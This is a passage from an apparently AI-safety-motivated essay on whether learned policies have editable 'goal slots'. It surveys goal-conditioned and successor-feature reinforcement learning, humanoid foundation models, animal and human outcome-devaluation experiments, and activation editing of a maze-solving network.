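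Many older tests of goal-reaching used only one goal, so a policy could do well on them without being flexible. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for policies that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and then have to reach goals they are given. It has 85 data sets from 8 types of environment, and each task has five test goals. One challenge is what the paper calls goal stitching. For example, the recordings may show a robot arm moving one object at a time, while the test goal requires it to move two in a row. The longest manipulation task combines up to 24 such actions.

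The designers aimed for each type of environment to include at least one task in which the best method of the time reached 20–30% of its goals. A low score on such a task therefore partly reflects how they chose the tasks, and does not show that goal-conditioned policies fail at most new goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) later used the benchmark without the goal input. It made each environment's five test goals into separate tasks with fixed rewards, so ten standard environments provide 50 tasks. High scores in this version would show that a method learns well from recordings, but not that one trained policy can switch between goals.

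### Goals unlike those in training

Results depend heavily on how a new goal differs from the training goals. The easiest new goals are close to familiar ones, like the second half of the squares in the seven-by-seven room. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, say that a UVFA handles new goals by interpolating, which means the network fills in values between the examples it has learned. This works if training covered the surrounding goals.

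Policies can also do well on goals that combine familiar parts in new ways. A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible goals, so any given test goal was almost certainly not in the network's training data. But training had included each bit as both 0 and 1, and the network only needed to learn to flip the bits that differ from the goal. Goals in an entirely new region are harder, as the 24% result for the fourth room suggests.

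Some goals can't be expressed through the goal input. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as three coordinates, and R_g is a function that measures progress toward it. A user of a trained policy can change only z_g. For the robot arm, training has already fixed the coordinates to mean where the box should end up, so no coordinates mean "turn the box on its side" or "keep the box away from the edge".

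A goal can also be too detailed. OGBench describes a goal as a complete state of the environment, so someone who wants the vase on the table would also have to say whether the lamp should be on. The arm's goals specify only where the object should be. Other designs accept a broader range of goals, for instance as weights for a reward function or a sentence in ordinary language.

### A goal slot without search

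The robot arm's policy passes the retargetability test for a wide range of targets, because it stays competent when given three new coordinates. But it doesn't search when it acts. The policy network takes the situation and the goal and returns a movement in one pass, without comparing plans or individual movements. A UVFA that chooses the action with the highest Q does make one comparison, as the chess network did, but it learned the values it compares earlier.

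The arm's policy, like the toy car, is therefore retargetable even though it doesn't search. A system can also search without being retargetable, since a programmer could write a route planner that always heads for Seattle. A goal-conditioned policy that doesn't search isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one, although it has an explicit goal. It is closer to Carlsmith's clean goal-directedness, which leaves open how the goal-pursuing engine works.

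The slot might not contain a goal. The network receives *s* and *g* in the same way, as numbers, so perhaps *g* is one more fact about the world and the policy has a single permanent goal of bringing the box to the target. Changing the coordinates would then leave the policy's goal the same, just as moving the cheese leaves the mouse's goal the same.

The thermostat raised a similar problem, and the same solution works here. The arm's policy receives the position of the box relative to the gripper and the position of the target relative to the box. Moving the target 10 cm to the left changes only the second input, and the arm picks up the box and carries it there. A false report that the box is 10 cm further right changes both inputs, and the gripper closes on air. Such false reports caused the failures on the real arm. Both changes shift the target's position relative to the box by the same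 amount, but only the false report interferes with finding the box, so an experimenter can distinguish a change of target from a change of information.

We can describe the policy as always having the goal "bring the box to the target", just as we can describe A* as always having the goal of reaching whatever destination the user enters. If such descriptions ruled out a change of goal, no system with a goal input could be retargeted.

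### Separate policies with a switch

A more serious objection is that a bundle of separate policies with a switch would also pass the test. Horde is a real example. An experimenter could redirect the robot by selecting another demon, and the robot would do about as well as one trained for that goal alone, so R would be close to 1. But the switch only determines which demon is in control, much like the switch on the toy car, and doesn't contain a goal that the demons use. If this is enough for a goal slot, anyone can create one by adding a switch between two unrelated programs.

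A defender of the test could reply that a policy has a real goal slot only if its goals share the machinery that turns a goal into actions. The toy car's two routines share a battery and wheels, and Horde's demons share the features they compute from the sensors, but each routine or demon has its own way of choosing actions. On this view, one could detect the required sharing in two ways.

One is to test whether learning transfers to new goals. Horde has no policy for a ninth sensor, whereas the UVFA had some success in a room that had never contained a goal. This test needs a stronger comparison than random behaviour, however, because a switch between existing policies can produce the same results as transfer. Suppose a bundle has tables for 13 squares of the grid, arranged like the squares of one colour on a chessboard, and its switch selects the table for the square nearest the goal. When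 the goal is one of the other 12 squares, the piece stops exactly one square away. If the scoring allows an error of one square, the bundle succeeds every time without having learned anything about the new goals.

This doubt applies to the random half of the seven-by-seven room, since most of the test goals there probably had a trained goal next to them. The fourth room is better evidence despite its lower score, because the nearest trained goal was outside it. Such a switch would usually have led the agent out of the room or kept it from entering.

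Learning from less data is not strong evidence that a policy uses shared machinery for different goals. Kaelbling's table has separate entries for each goal, yet it learned from a tenth of the usual data because one experience can update many entries. She points out that this doesn't speed up learning for the goal the agent is currently pursuing. Shared machinery should speed up learning for that goal too, and an experiment by Andrychowicz and colleagues suggests that it does. They gave the robot arm the same goal in every attempt. Relabelling still improved learning greatly, although the relabelled steps were mostly about other goals, which would have had separate entries in a table. Practice at other goals must therefore have improved the policy for this one.

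The second way to detect sharing is to compare the length of the system's description with that of a bundle. For *n* goals, a bundle needs roughly

F + nP

numbers, where P is the size of one policy and F is the size of any parts the policies share. Horde's eight demons needed about 49,000 weights for their policies, and each further demon would add another 6,150. The bit-flipping network had one hidden layer of 256 units, which comes to about 39,000 weights for 50 bits. A bundle for the same 10¹⁵ goals would be far too large to store even if each policy were a single number. The network can't contain a separate policy for each goal, so most of what it has learned must apply to many goals.

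But the length of a description depends on how one writes it, as it did for edits to the single-goal table. The 625-entry table is a bundle of 25 tables that share no machinery. The same moves can be produced by a short rule that uses the same machinery for every goal: go sideways to the goal's column, then up or down to its row, then stop. As with the single-goal table, the two behave differently only on a larger grid, where only the rule still works. Transfer therefore seems a better test than description length, because it can distinguish two systems without an agreed language for describing them.

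The rule also shows that a policy can have shared machinery without doing search, since the rule never compares two routes. If someone builds a wall across the grid, the piece may get stuck behind it, while a planner with an updated map finds a way around. So requiring shared machinery excludes Horde and the toy car but still admits amortized policies.

The requirement makes having a goal slot a matter of degree. A network could handle most goals with common machinery and a few with special routines, and many such mixtures could produce a partly successful transfer like the UVFA's in the fourth room. How much this matters depends on why someone applies the test. If the concern is that a thief could redirect a delivery robot to one particular address, a bundle of policies that already includes that address is as dangerous as a policy with a true goal slot. The difference matters for addresses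 that nobody trained the robot to reach, because the bundle has no policy for them and the shared policy may still get there.

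## Agents that store predictions and take the reward separately

A reward function can express goals that the robot arm's three coordinates can't, such as keeping the box away from the edge of the table. But the values an ordinary agent learns already combine what will happen with how much it is worth. The agent in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) instead stores predictions of what will happen and takes how much each thing is worth as a separate input.

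### Successor features

The designer first chooses some *features*, which are quantities the agent may collect at each step, such as food and water. The list φ gives the amounts collected in one step, and the list **w** gives the worth of one unit of each. The reward for a step is

r = φ · **w** = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The *successor features* ψ(s, a) are the total amounts the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual policy, with a discount γ for each step of delay:

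ψ(s, a) = E[φ_{t+1} + γφ_{t+2} + γ²φ_{t+3} + …]

Since the same **w** multiplies every term, the agent can add up the features first and multiply once at the end:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · **w**

Suppose a robot stands at a fork, and neither path offers any further choices. The left path has two portions of food at the second step and one portion of water at the fifth. The right path has three portions of water at the third step and one portion of food at the fourth. The robot has stored the discounted totals of food and water for each path, using a discount factor of 0.9, and someone gives it one of two sets of weights for food and water.

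| Action | Food | Water | Value if hungry, **w** = (1, 0.1) | Value if thirsty, **w** = (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.80 | 0.66 | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| Right | 0.73 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 2.50 |

Changing two numbers immediately reverses the choice. The robot does four multiplications and compares two sums without searching over plans, and it would do no more work if the paths were a thousand steps long.

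Barreto and colleagues also motivate **w** with the examples of hunger and thirst, and of a firm whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change. They add that a weight could reflect how available a thing is, which would make **w** partly information about the world. But if the stream dries up and someone sets the weight of water to zero, the robot will also ignore a full bottle, so that edit changes its goal. To correct only the robot's information, someone would have to change the stored predictions.

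### Bread that the predictions leave out

Successor features depend on the policy the agent follows after its first action. Suppose a robot is passing a room with an apple and a loaf of bread, and it can take only one of them. Throughout training, it entered and took the apple at the second step. Its stored predictions are therefore 0.9 apples and no bread for entering, and zero of both for walking past. If someone then sets **w** to value only bread, both actions have a value of zero, so the robot has no reason to enter.

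If someone carries the robot to the bread, the robot may still take it, provided that it tried taking it at some point in training. The new **w** can improve the robot's current action, but the predictions assume that the robot will return to its old policy afterwards. A planner with a map of the room would find the bread on its own.

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this limit. The researchers trained agents to fetch some objects in a maze, then asked them to fetch others that they could have reached but had never pursued. An agent with successor features succeeded 7.65% of the time. A goal-conditioned value function never succeeded, and hindsight relabelling reached 5.56%. The researchers' own method succeeded 97.74% of the time. During training, it uses a model of the maze to simulate fetching the other objects and stores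 the results, so it helps only with goals that the agent has already practised in simulation.

### Combining several stored policies

An agent can also store successor features for several policies. *Generalized policy improvement* then chooses the action with the best prediction under any of them:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψᵢ(s, a) · **w**

The robot might have one policy that takes the apple and another that takes the bread. The prediction for entering under the second policy is 0.9 loaves, so a robot that values bread goes in. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well on the new reward as every stored policy.

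An agent that chooses among stored policies can do better than all of them. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a commute. The agent knows three routes to the office: one through café A, one through café B, and one that goes through a park to café A and then to café B. On a day when coffee, food and a short walk all matter, the best plan is to go straight to A, then to B, then to work. At home, the route through A looks best, so the agent sets off on it. At A it compares the routes again, and now the rest of the park route looks best. The agent ends up taking a route that none of its policies follows. If it didn't know the park route, it would never go from A to B.

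So the method can join known pieces of behaviour but can't invent a missing one. A second theorem limits the damage when the predictions are exact:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · φ_max · (distance from **w** to the nearest trained **w**)

Here φ_max is the size of the largest feature list. With a discount of 0.9 and at most one item per step, the loss is at most 20 times the distance, so a distance of 0.1 limits the loss to 2. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 10. The distance between valuing only apples and valuing only bread is about 1.4, which gives a bound of about 28. That bound guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 10 anyway. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the features can express exactly.

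The 2020 article describes a test on a ten-by-ten grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. The agent learned one policy that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. When given a reward for collecting coffee and avoiding food, it immediately did reasonably well, although it had never practised avoiding anything. An ordinary agent that learned this task from scratch did much worse at first but eventually did better.

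In the 2016 experiments, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 targets also improved on 8 others. But the researchers had given it 12 features, one for the distance to each target, so they had built in a way to specify all 12 goals in advance.

Horde's switch selected only one demon, whereas **w** scores every policy's predictions at every step, which can produce a new course of action. How much this adds depends on which policies the agent keeps. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, which uses the algorithm as a model of human choice, notes that in its small task an agent that keeps every policy from training chooses exactly as a planner would. The agent's choices differ from the planner's only when it keeps just the policies that were best in training.

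### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, the designer has to choose the features and which policies to store. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a network that takes a description of a policy as input and returns the successor features for that policy, so the designer doesn't have to choose which policies to store. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, also let the system learn the features.

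They start from the *successor measure* M(s, a, s′), which is the expected number of visits to situation s′ after action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits discounted. This amounts to having one feature for every situation, so it gives the value of any reward function: multiply the visits to each situation by its reward, and add up. A large world has far too many situations for such a table. Touati and Ollivier therefore train two networks, F (forward) and B (backward), each of which returns a list of *d* numbers, so that

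M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

The list *z*, also *d* numbers long, specifies a policy. In every situation, policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. To get a policy for a new reward *r*, the user computes

z_r = Σ r(s′)B(s′)

or, in a large world, an average over a sample of situations. The agent then follows the policy for z_r.

Under reward *r*, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following π_z is the sum of F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · r(s′) over all s′, which equals F(s, a, z) · z_r. If *z* is z_r, the policy always picks the action that maximizes this value. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own true values, and Bellman's theory implies that such a policy is optimal. If training is perfect, the result holds for every bounded reward function.

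The bread is no longer a problem if the training data include it. Training covers many values of *z*, so the system learns predictions for policies that go for the bread before anyone sets it as a goal. A user can also combine the goals of reaching one situation and avoiding another by subtracting a multiple of the second situation's B from the first's. This covers requests such as keeping the box away from the edge.

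Perfect training is a strong condition. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that *d* numbers can't hold everything about a reward, and that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs *d* to be at least the number of pairs of situations and actions. That number is 100 on the five-by-five grid, but infinite with continuous positions. With any smaller *d*, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is a worst-case result, and the rewards people care about may be much easier to represent.

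Zheng and colleagues also note that the predictions depend on the policies and the policies on the predictions, so it is unclear whether training converges. Their simpler version learns predictions only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy by one step for each new reward. This is similar to the robot that expected to return to its old habits, and it does not guarantee optimal behaviour. Yet across ten control domains it performed 24% better on average than the original method.

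### Humanoids given new rewards

The clearest comparison with agents trained for each task comes from Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained it with forward-backward representations and about 29 hours of recorded human motion, without any of the test rewards. They then gave it 45 reward functions, 50 target poses, and recorded motions to imitate. For each kind of task, they compared its scores with those of the best algorithm retrained for each individual task.

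| Task | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing a new reward | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Reaching a pose (success) | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Imitating an unfamiliar motion (success) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The first row comes close to retained competence as defined earlier, with R at 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger, provided that a humanoid with an unrelated *z* would score near zero. The comparison slightly favors the retrained agents, because the researchers took the best of five training runs for each. Fifty human judges also watched clips of the smaller model and the retrained agents. They found that the two completed the reward tasks about equally often, and that the model moved more like a person in 83% of cases.

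A planner that could consult the exact simulator scored about 18% higher than the smaller model on the rewards, and about the same as the larger one. The planner needed at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps. The smaller model took 12 seconds, about 10 of which it spent scoring sample situations with the new reward and computing *z*.

The system also has an objective that the user doesn't set. Training rewarded every policy for resembling the recorded motions, and changing *z* doesn't remove that preference. It probably helps with walking and jumping, but Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model does poorly on tasks far from the recordings, such as moving along the ground. The model also receives information only about its own body, so no *z* can make it fetch an object.

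*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1. A single model made the robot sit, crouch, walk at a requested speed or raise its arms, depending on the reward it was given. When the researchers added two rewards together, the robot walked backwards with its arms raised. They judged these trials by eye. In simulation, the model scored about 26% lower on rewards than an idealized version that had full information about the robot's body and no random variation in the physics. Neither version was trained specifically for one reward, so this figure does not measure retained competence.

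Computing *z* from a small random sample was also unreliable. For one of two rewards Li and colleagues examined closely, a few samples produced very poor behaviour. When the formula gives a bad *z*, researchers can search for a better one without changing the network. With a 4 kg weight attached to its body, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. After the researchers searched for a better *z* in simulation, it stood for more than 15 seconds.

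### Networks that write a policy

A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first uses an ordinary algorithm to solve many tasks, each described by a few numbers that specify its reward and physics. It then trains a hypernetwork to turn a task's description into the weights of a near-optimal policy. Given a new description, the hypernetwork produces a new policy without further training.

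Whether this counts as a small edit depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Changing the goal of the policy alone means replacing all its weights, because it has no goal slot, but the hypernetwork and policy together have a slot of a few numbers. The pair is a little like a training process compressed into a single fast step, except that it accepts only rewards that fit the form of its descriptions. A programmer can't enter a reward for a quantity that the descriptions leave out.

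### How the reward slot meets the test

In all these systems the goal slot is easy to find, because the designers put it at the input. The edit is also small, at two numbers for the fork and *d* numbers for a humanoid, however complicated the reward is. But someone still has to score enough sample situations to compute those numbers.

These agents can be given a wider range of goals than a policy that accepts only destinations, since the slot can hold preferences, things to avoid and mixtures of several aims. The range is limited more by the stored predictions than by the slot. Anyone can enter a weight for bread, but if the predictions don't include bread, the agent needs more training, which is more than a small edit. A planner doesn't need that training as long as its map shows the bread. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) accordingly lists planning with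 learned world models as a separate approach to handling new rewards.

The humanoid scores 0.61 to 0.72 on retained competence. This is well below the route planner's 1, but it is a clear pass for a system that runs no search over plans. Fast policies with stored predictions can therefore pass the test. The searchless chess network fails because its training combined the predictions with a single reward.

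The same systems do worse when the world changes and the reward stays the same. If someone swaps the two paths at the fork, a thirsty robot still turns right, toward what is now mostly food, until it learns new predictions. Changing **w** to make it turn left would compensate for its outdated predictions by giving it the wrong goal.

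## Rats and people after a reward loses its value

The robot at the fork adjusted at once when someone changed the value of food and water, but not when someone swapped the paths. Psychologists have long made the same two kinds of change with rats, and later with people, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the animal expects to get and how much the animal wants it now. A habit is a response that a situation triggers directly, regardless of the outcome.

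Drummond and Niv (2020) set out the two theories behind the distinction. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, so that the sight of a lever comes to trigger pressing. Edward Tolman thought that a rat learns what its action leads to. A hungry rat pressing a lever for food fits both theories. Their predictions differ only when the food becomes unattractive or pressing stops producing it.

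### The outcome devaluation test

The standard test of the first prediction, called outcome devaluation, has three steps:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with nausea induced by lithium chloride.
3. Return the rat to the lever and count its presses, without delivering any food.

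Experimenters withhold the food in the last step to prevent new learning. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could press, taste a pellet it now dislikes, and gradually learn to stop, even if it had never expected anything from pressing. Without pellets, it has to combine two separately learned facts, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the change in value should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows what pressing produces and can judge the pellets by its current needs.

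Illness might also reduce pressing for other reasons, for example by making the rat less active. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this with a second food. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing the lever and received the other regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Every rat had therefore pressed the lever, eaten both foods and acquired an aversion to one of them. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference came from which food the lever had produced.

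A companion test leaves the food attractive and breaks the link between pressing and food. One way to do this is to deliver pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press. The strength of the link is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a pellet follows 5% of presses and never arrives otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. If free pellets then start to arrive in 5% of the moments without a press, ΔP falls to 0 and pressing is wasted effort. On Tolman's theory, a rat that learns of the change should stop pressing, whereas on Thorndike's it should keep pressing for some time, because food still follows some presses and strengthens the habit.

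The two tests roughly correspond to turning a thermostat's dial and tampering with its sensor. Devaluation changes what the rat wants, while breaking the link changes what it knows about how to get it. But this correspondence depends on how we describe the rat's goal, as it did for the mouse and the cheese. If the goal is to eat this kind of pellet, illness removes the goal. If the goal is to eat food that agrees with it, illness only gives the rat new information about the pellets. Letting the rat eat its fill is less open to this second reading, because the rat learns nothing bad about the pellets.

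### Extended training and habits

Adams reported in 1982 that rats work less for a food that has lost its value if they have had moderate training, but keep pressing the lever for it if they have had extensive training. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit.

In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats that had received lithium chloride ate significantly fewer of the pellets, but their lever pressing did not show a matching fall. The rats had learned that the food was bad, but that preference was no longer connected to their lever pressing. The result of a devaluation test therefore applies to a particular action, and the same animal can pass for one action and fail for another.

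The amount of practice needed to make behavior insensitive to devaluation varies widely. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever entered the cage. The 13 rats adjusted to devaluation after one training session but were insensitive to it by the second test, after six sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats whose pressing was insensitive from the beginning, the reverse of the usual order. Insensitivity alone therefore doesn't prove that an animal has had long practice.

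How a rat earns its food matters too. Rats become insensitive more readily when a reward becomes available after a certain time than when it comes after a certain number of presses. De Wit and colleagues also cite work in which rats that could choose between two responses stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* became insensitive despite having two levers, but a separate signal indicated which one to press.

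### Stored values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, observed that theories based on stored values explain many findings about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but give an incomplete picture of how the brain controls action. Their own account, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), has two controllers. One stores, or caches, a single number for each action and adjusts it after each reward:

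Q(press) ← Q(press) + α · (reward − Q(press))

The other plans. It stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it is needed:

Q(press) = P(pellet | press) · V(pellet)

V(pellet) is what a pellet is worth to the rat at that moment. Suppose half the presses produce a pellet and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. Both controllers then value pressing at 5. If illness reduces V(pellet) to 0, the planner's value for pressing drops to 0 before the rat touches the lever again, while the cached value is still 5.

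The cached value also falls during the test, because no press earns anything. With α at 0.1, it is 4.5 after one press and about 1.7 after ten. Experimenters therefore keep the test short and compare the rats with others whose food kept its value.

In the planner's formula, V(pellet) is a goal slot. The cached number has no such slot because it is a record of past rewards that leaves out what they were. A direct optimizer differs from an amortized policy in the same way. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) explain that a planner can change its policy to suit a goal without relearning its model of the world, but that planning takes more time and computation than using cached values.

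Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever controller is likely to be more accurate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it is more reliable early in training. Cached values need many repetitions to become accurate, but using them takes almost no computation. Planning requires a chain of calculations in which errors can build up, so in a stable task the cached values eventually become more reliable. This would explain why extended training produces habits, and why the switch from planning to habit is usually harmless. The switch causes a mistake only when the value of the outcome changes, as it does in these experiments.

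Brain lesions provide evidence for separate systems. Daw summarizes studies in which rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum learned to press normally but never formed habits. Rats with damage to the nearby dorsomedial striatum or to parts of the prefrontal cortex behaved habitually even after little training. These results are stronger evidence for two systems than for the claim that one stores values and the other plans, because a direct link between stimulus and response would also persist after a change in the food's value.

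### Changed rewards and changed paths

An agent can also store predictions of what will follow an action and combine them with current rewards, as the agents with successor features do. Such an agent passes the devaluation test without planning, so a rat that stops pressing may not have a planner either. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how choices that look planned could come from learning mechanisms like those that produce cached values.

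Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed a task that separates the three possibilities. People watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Suppose picture 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which pays 10, while picture 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which pays 1. People learn to prefer starting from picture 1. The experimenters then showed only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards swapped, so that 5 paid 1 and 6 paid 10, or the paths swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Both changes make picture 2 the better start, but nobody saw pictures 1 and 2 again before choosing between them.

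| What the agent stores | Choice after the rewards change places | Choice after the paths change places |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each starting picture | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| A prediction of where each start leads | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| A map of single steps, for planning | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |

Fifty-eight people each played 20 games, some with changed rewards, some with changed paths and some with no change. Their preferences shifted most when the rewards had changed. They shifted less when the paths had changed, and people took longer to answer in those games.

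None of the three agents behaves like this on its own. An agent that relied only on stored predictions would have ignored the changed paths, and a planner would have handled both changes equally well. Momennejad and colleagues got the best fit from a mixture of planning and stored predictions. The slower answers are consistent with people planning more where they needed to, although the researchers present this only as a possibility.

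A planner that learned about rewards faster than about paths might produce the same results, so a second experiment addressed this explanation. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door in the first room and another in the next. In an added condition, the paths stayed the same, but a large reward appeared in a final room that people previously had little reason to visit. Reaching it required different choices in both earlier rooms. Stored predictions fail here because they are based on the old choice in the second room. The robot with successor features missed the bread for the same reason.

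The odds that someone switched to the better first door were about twice as high after an ordinary change of rewards as after either a change of paths or the appearance of this new reward. If people were just slow to learn about paths, they should have handled the new reward as well as any other changed reward. Researchers have not abandoned that explanation, however. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which used all three kinds of change with 130 low-risk drinkers, includes simulations of a planner that learns about rewards three times as fast as about paths.

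Stored predictions would make people easy to redirect toward a different reward but slow to notice that an old route no longer leads where it did. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* calls such behaviour "not fully goal-directed", which is reasonable if goal-directed action must pass both of the psychologists' tests. Only the response to a changed reward matters for retargeting, and people did well on that test.

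### Attempts to create habits in people

If cached values take over with practice, people who practise a simple action long enough should also stop adjusting to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who trained for one day did not. De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce habits in five experiments, and the last two closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

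| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key for coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

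In every experiment, people responded less for the outcome that no longer mattered. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, people cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected. This adjustment did not weaken steadily with training in any of the experiments. In the noise task, the groups with 4 and 48 training trials adjusted by different amounts, but the group with 96 adjusted as much as the group with 4. In the coin task and both snack tasks, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

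The researchers ended the popcorn experiment with a test under time pressure, which should favour habits. People pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other one, however long they had trained. Yet those who had trained for three days were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to. An action can apparently come to feel automatic while still depending on whether the person wants its outcome.

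De Wit and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may form habits but easily override them in a quiet laboratory, whereas Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner. Participants in the replications were also reminded on every day of training that they did not have to keep pressing for unwanted food, while the original study gave this instruction only on the first day. Or the training may have been much too short, since a diary study found that people needed an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Some people also kept responding for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack tasks, so the experiments do not rule out habits, but more practice within the range tested did not strengthen them.

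*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) lists two further failures to replicate Tricomi's result, but newer methods have had more success. That paper trained people with a game on a mobile app, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards than the others, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which does not fit easily with the idea that repetition alone creates habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour. Its first experiment excluded about half of the participants and its second about 30%, and nobody has yet checked whether the results agree with other measures of habit.

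The link between habits and cached values is also uncertain in people. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that used a separate decision task to estimate how much each person planned and relied on cached values. People who planned more adjusted better to devaluation, as the theory predicts, but reliance on cached values was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In an exploratory analysis in the app study, however, learning from cached values was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and planning was unrelated to either goal-directed or habitual behaviour.

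The test is hard to interpret partly because it defines habit as the absence of goal-directed control. Someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may have a strong habit or may be bad at using knowledge about outcomes. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often fail to adjust when an outcome loses its value, and de Wit and colleagues think the evidence points mainly to weak goal-directed control. Similarly, a trained network that fails to change its behavior may lack a goal slot, or it may have one that the experimenter's edit did not reach.

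### Losing a goal and gaining another

A fall in pressing is evidence that the value of the food controls the action, but not that the rat could pursue a different goal. Devaluation lowers the rat's pursuit of the old goal g, while the retained-competence ratio R also requires a score on a new goal g′. A rat that sits still after losing interest in pellets has no such score. A delivery robot that cancelled its trip whenever the customer no longer wanted the parcel could pass the same test, even if nobody could send it to a different address.

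Experiments with two rewards come closer to a goal swap. In the castle, people changed doors to reach what had become the better reward, and in the snack experiments they kept working for the food they still wanted. But the participants had learned in training which actions led to each reward. Someone who switched between two separately learned routines, like the toy car, would do just as well. A more demanding test would be to let a hungry rat learn its way through a maze to food, passing a water bottle in a side passage, and then make it thirsty. If it went straight to the water, it would be using what it had learned for a goal it had not pursued there before.

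Even that rat would have a narrow range of goals. The experimenter can't set the animal's values directly and has to change them through hunger, thirst or illness. Such a change often affects an action only after the animal has tasted the food in its new state. Thirst can make water more attractive, but no such treatment would make a rat value moving a vase to a certain spot, whereas changing a few memory registers gave Flint's robot that goal.

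## Two game-playing networks edited from the inside

An experimenter can read and overwrite any internal value in an artificial neural network, unlike in a rat. An *activation edit* changes the values the network computes as it runs, but not its weights, which are the numbers set by training. This is similar to changing the memory registers of Flint's robot, except that nobody has labelled what the network's values represent.

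Two research groups edited the internals of networks that play simple games on a grid. Neither network takes a goal as a separate input, so any goal slot would have to come from training rather than design.

### A maze network with an ambiguous goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a simulated mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Other researchers had trained the network on 100,000 random mazes, where reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the run. It has 15 layers and 3.5 million weights, and it turns a picture of the maze into a probability for each of five actions (four moves and staying put).

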